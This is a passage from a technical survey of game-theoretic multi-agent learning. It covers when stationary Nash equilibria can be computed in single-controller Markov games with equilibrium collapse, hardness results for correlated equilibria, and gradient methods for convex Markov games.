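A stationary Nash equilibrium can be found if the game has two properties. The first is a single controller, meaning that one player alone determines the transitions, although everyone may affect the rewards. The second is equilibrium collapse, meaning that if each player separately follows its own part of a CCE, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Collapse fails in the game of the two friends who want to meet. If a mediator tosses a coin and sends both to the café or both to the park, the first friend gets 1.5 on average and would get at most 1 by ignoring the mediator, so this is a CCE. If each friend tosses a separate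 coin, the first friend gets only 0.75 on average and could get 1 by always going to the café, so this is not a Nash equilibrium.

Two-player zero-sum games have equilibrium collapse, and so do some multiplayer zero-sum games whose rewards split into pairwise interactions. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that their $1/\epsilon^2$ bound for optimistic gradient descent in single-controller zero-sum games extends to all single-controller games with equilibrium collapse. The proof requires only that the weighted inner product in the Minty condition be non-negative when summed over the whole run, and the reference equilibrium may depend on the policies the players have used.

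Neither property is enough by itself. The turn-based games of Daskalakis and colleagues have equilibrium collapse, but the players alternate in controlling the transitions. Farina and colleagues (2026) proved that stationary CCE are still PPAD-hard to compute with a single controller, even with two players and two actions each. In their construction, the second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, so it copies any action that the controller clearly favours. The controller's immediate reward depends mainly on the second player's action, so the controller chooses based on where each action leads. These incentives again make the players' choices compute the values of a circuit, even though their actions can now be correlated.

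The hardness disappears if the players draw one random seed at the start that selects a stationary policy for each of them. The controller's policy alone determines how often the players visit each state. The controller's payoff is linear in the frequencies of its state-action pairs, and once these are fixed, every other player's payoff is linear in its own policy. Standard no-regret methods therefore work efficiently, and the collection of policies they produce is a CCE. The shared seed lets the players coordinate their actions across states, which they cannot do through a mediator who looks only at the current state. The problem is also easy if the controller has no influence on the rewards. The other players can then compute a CCE separately in each state, and the controller solves an ordinary MDP.

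### Utilities that are not sums of rewards

A sum of rewards cannot express every goal. For example, no fixed reward per visit makes splitting time evenly between two rooms better than every other split. In a convex Markov game, a player's utility is a concave function of its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. An entropy term in the utility rewards exploration, and a penalty on the distance between the player's shares and an expert's can be used for imitation learning.

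*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (February 2026) extends player-by-player gradient domination to these games and to a larger class in which a utility may depend on every player's occupancy measure, as when a team of robots has to cover an area. The utility must be jointly concave in the occupancy measures, because one player's deviation also changes how often the others visit each state. By concavity, the gain from a deviation is at most its first-order part. That part is linear in the occupancy measures, so it equals the gain in an ordinary Markov game with suitable fixed rewards, where gradient domination bounds it.

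Stationary joint policies are therefore again exactly the Nash equilibria if the starting distribution covers every state. This gives a short proof that an equilibrium exists. A projected gradient step maps the set of joint policies continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some joint policy unchanged, and that policy is an equilibrium.

The convergence theorems again require the game to have more structure. If the utilities have a potential, projected gradient ascent with exact gradients finds an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium in order $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations. With sampled gradients, it needs order $1/\epsilon^4$ samples if the players can query a simulator and order $1/\epsilon^5$ if they learn from ordinary play. Markov potential games are a special case, for which both sample bounds improve on the original $1/\epsilon^6$.

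*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) gives the first policy gradient methods proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum convex Markov games. In one method, one player's learning is nested inside the other's, while in the second method the players take turns. Both methods use regularisation to stabilise the policies and work with inexact gradients, so the players do not have to reveal their policies to each other. General-sum convex games have no such guarantee, and they include Shapley's game, where gradient steps lead away from the only equilibrium.
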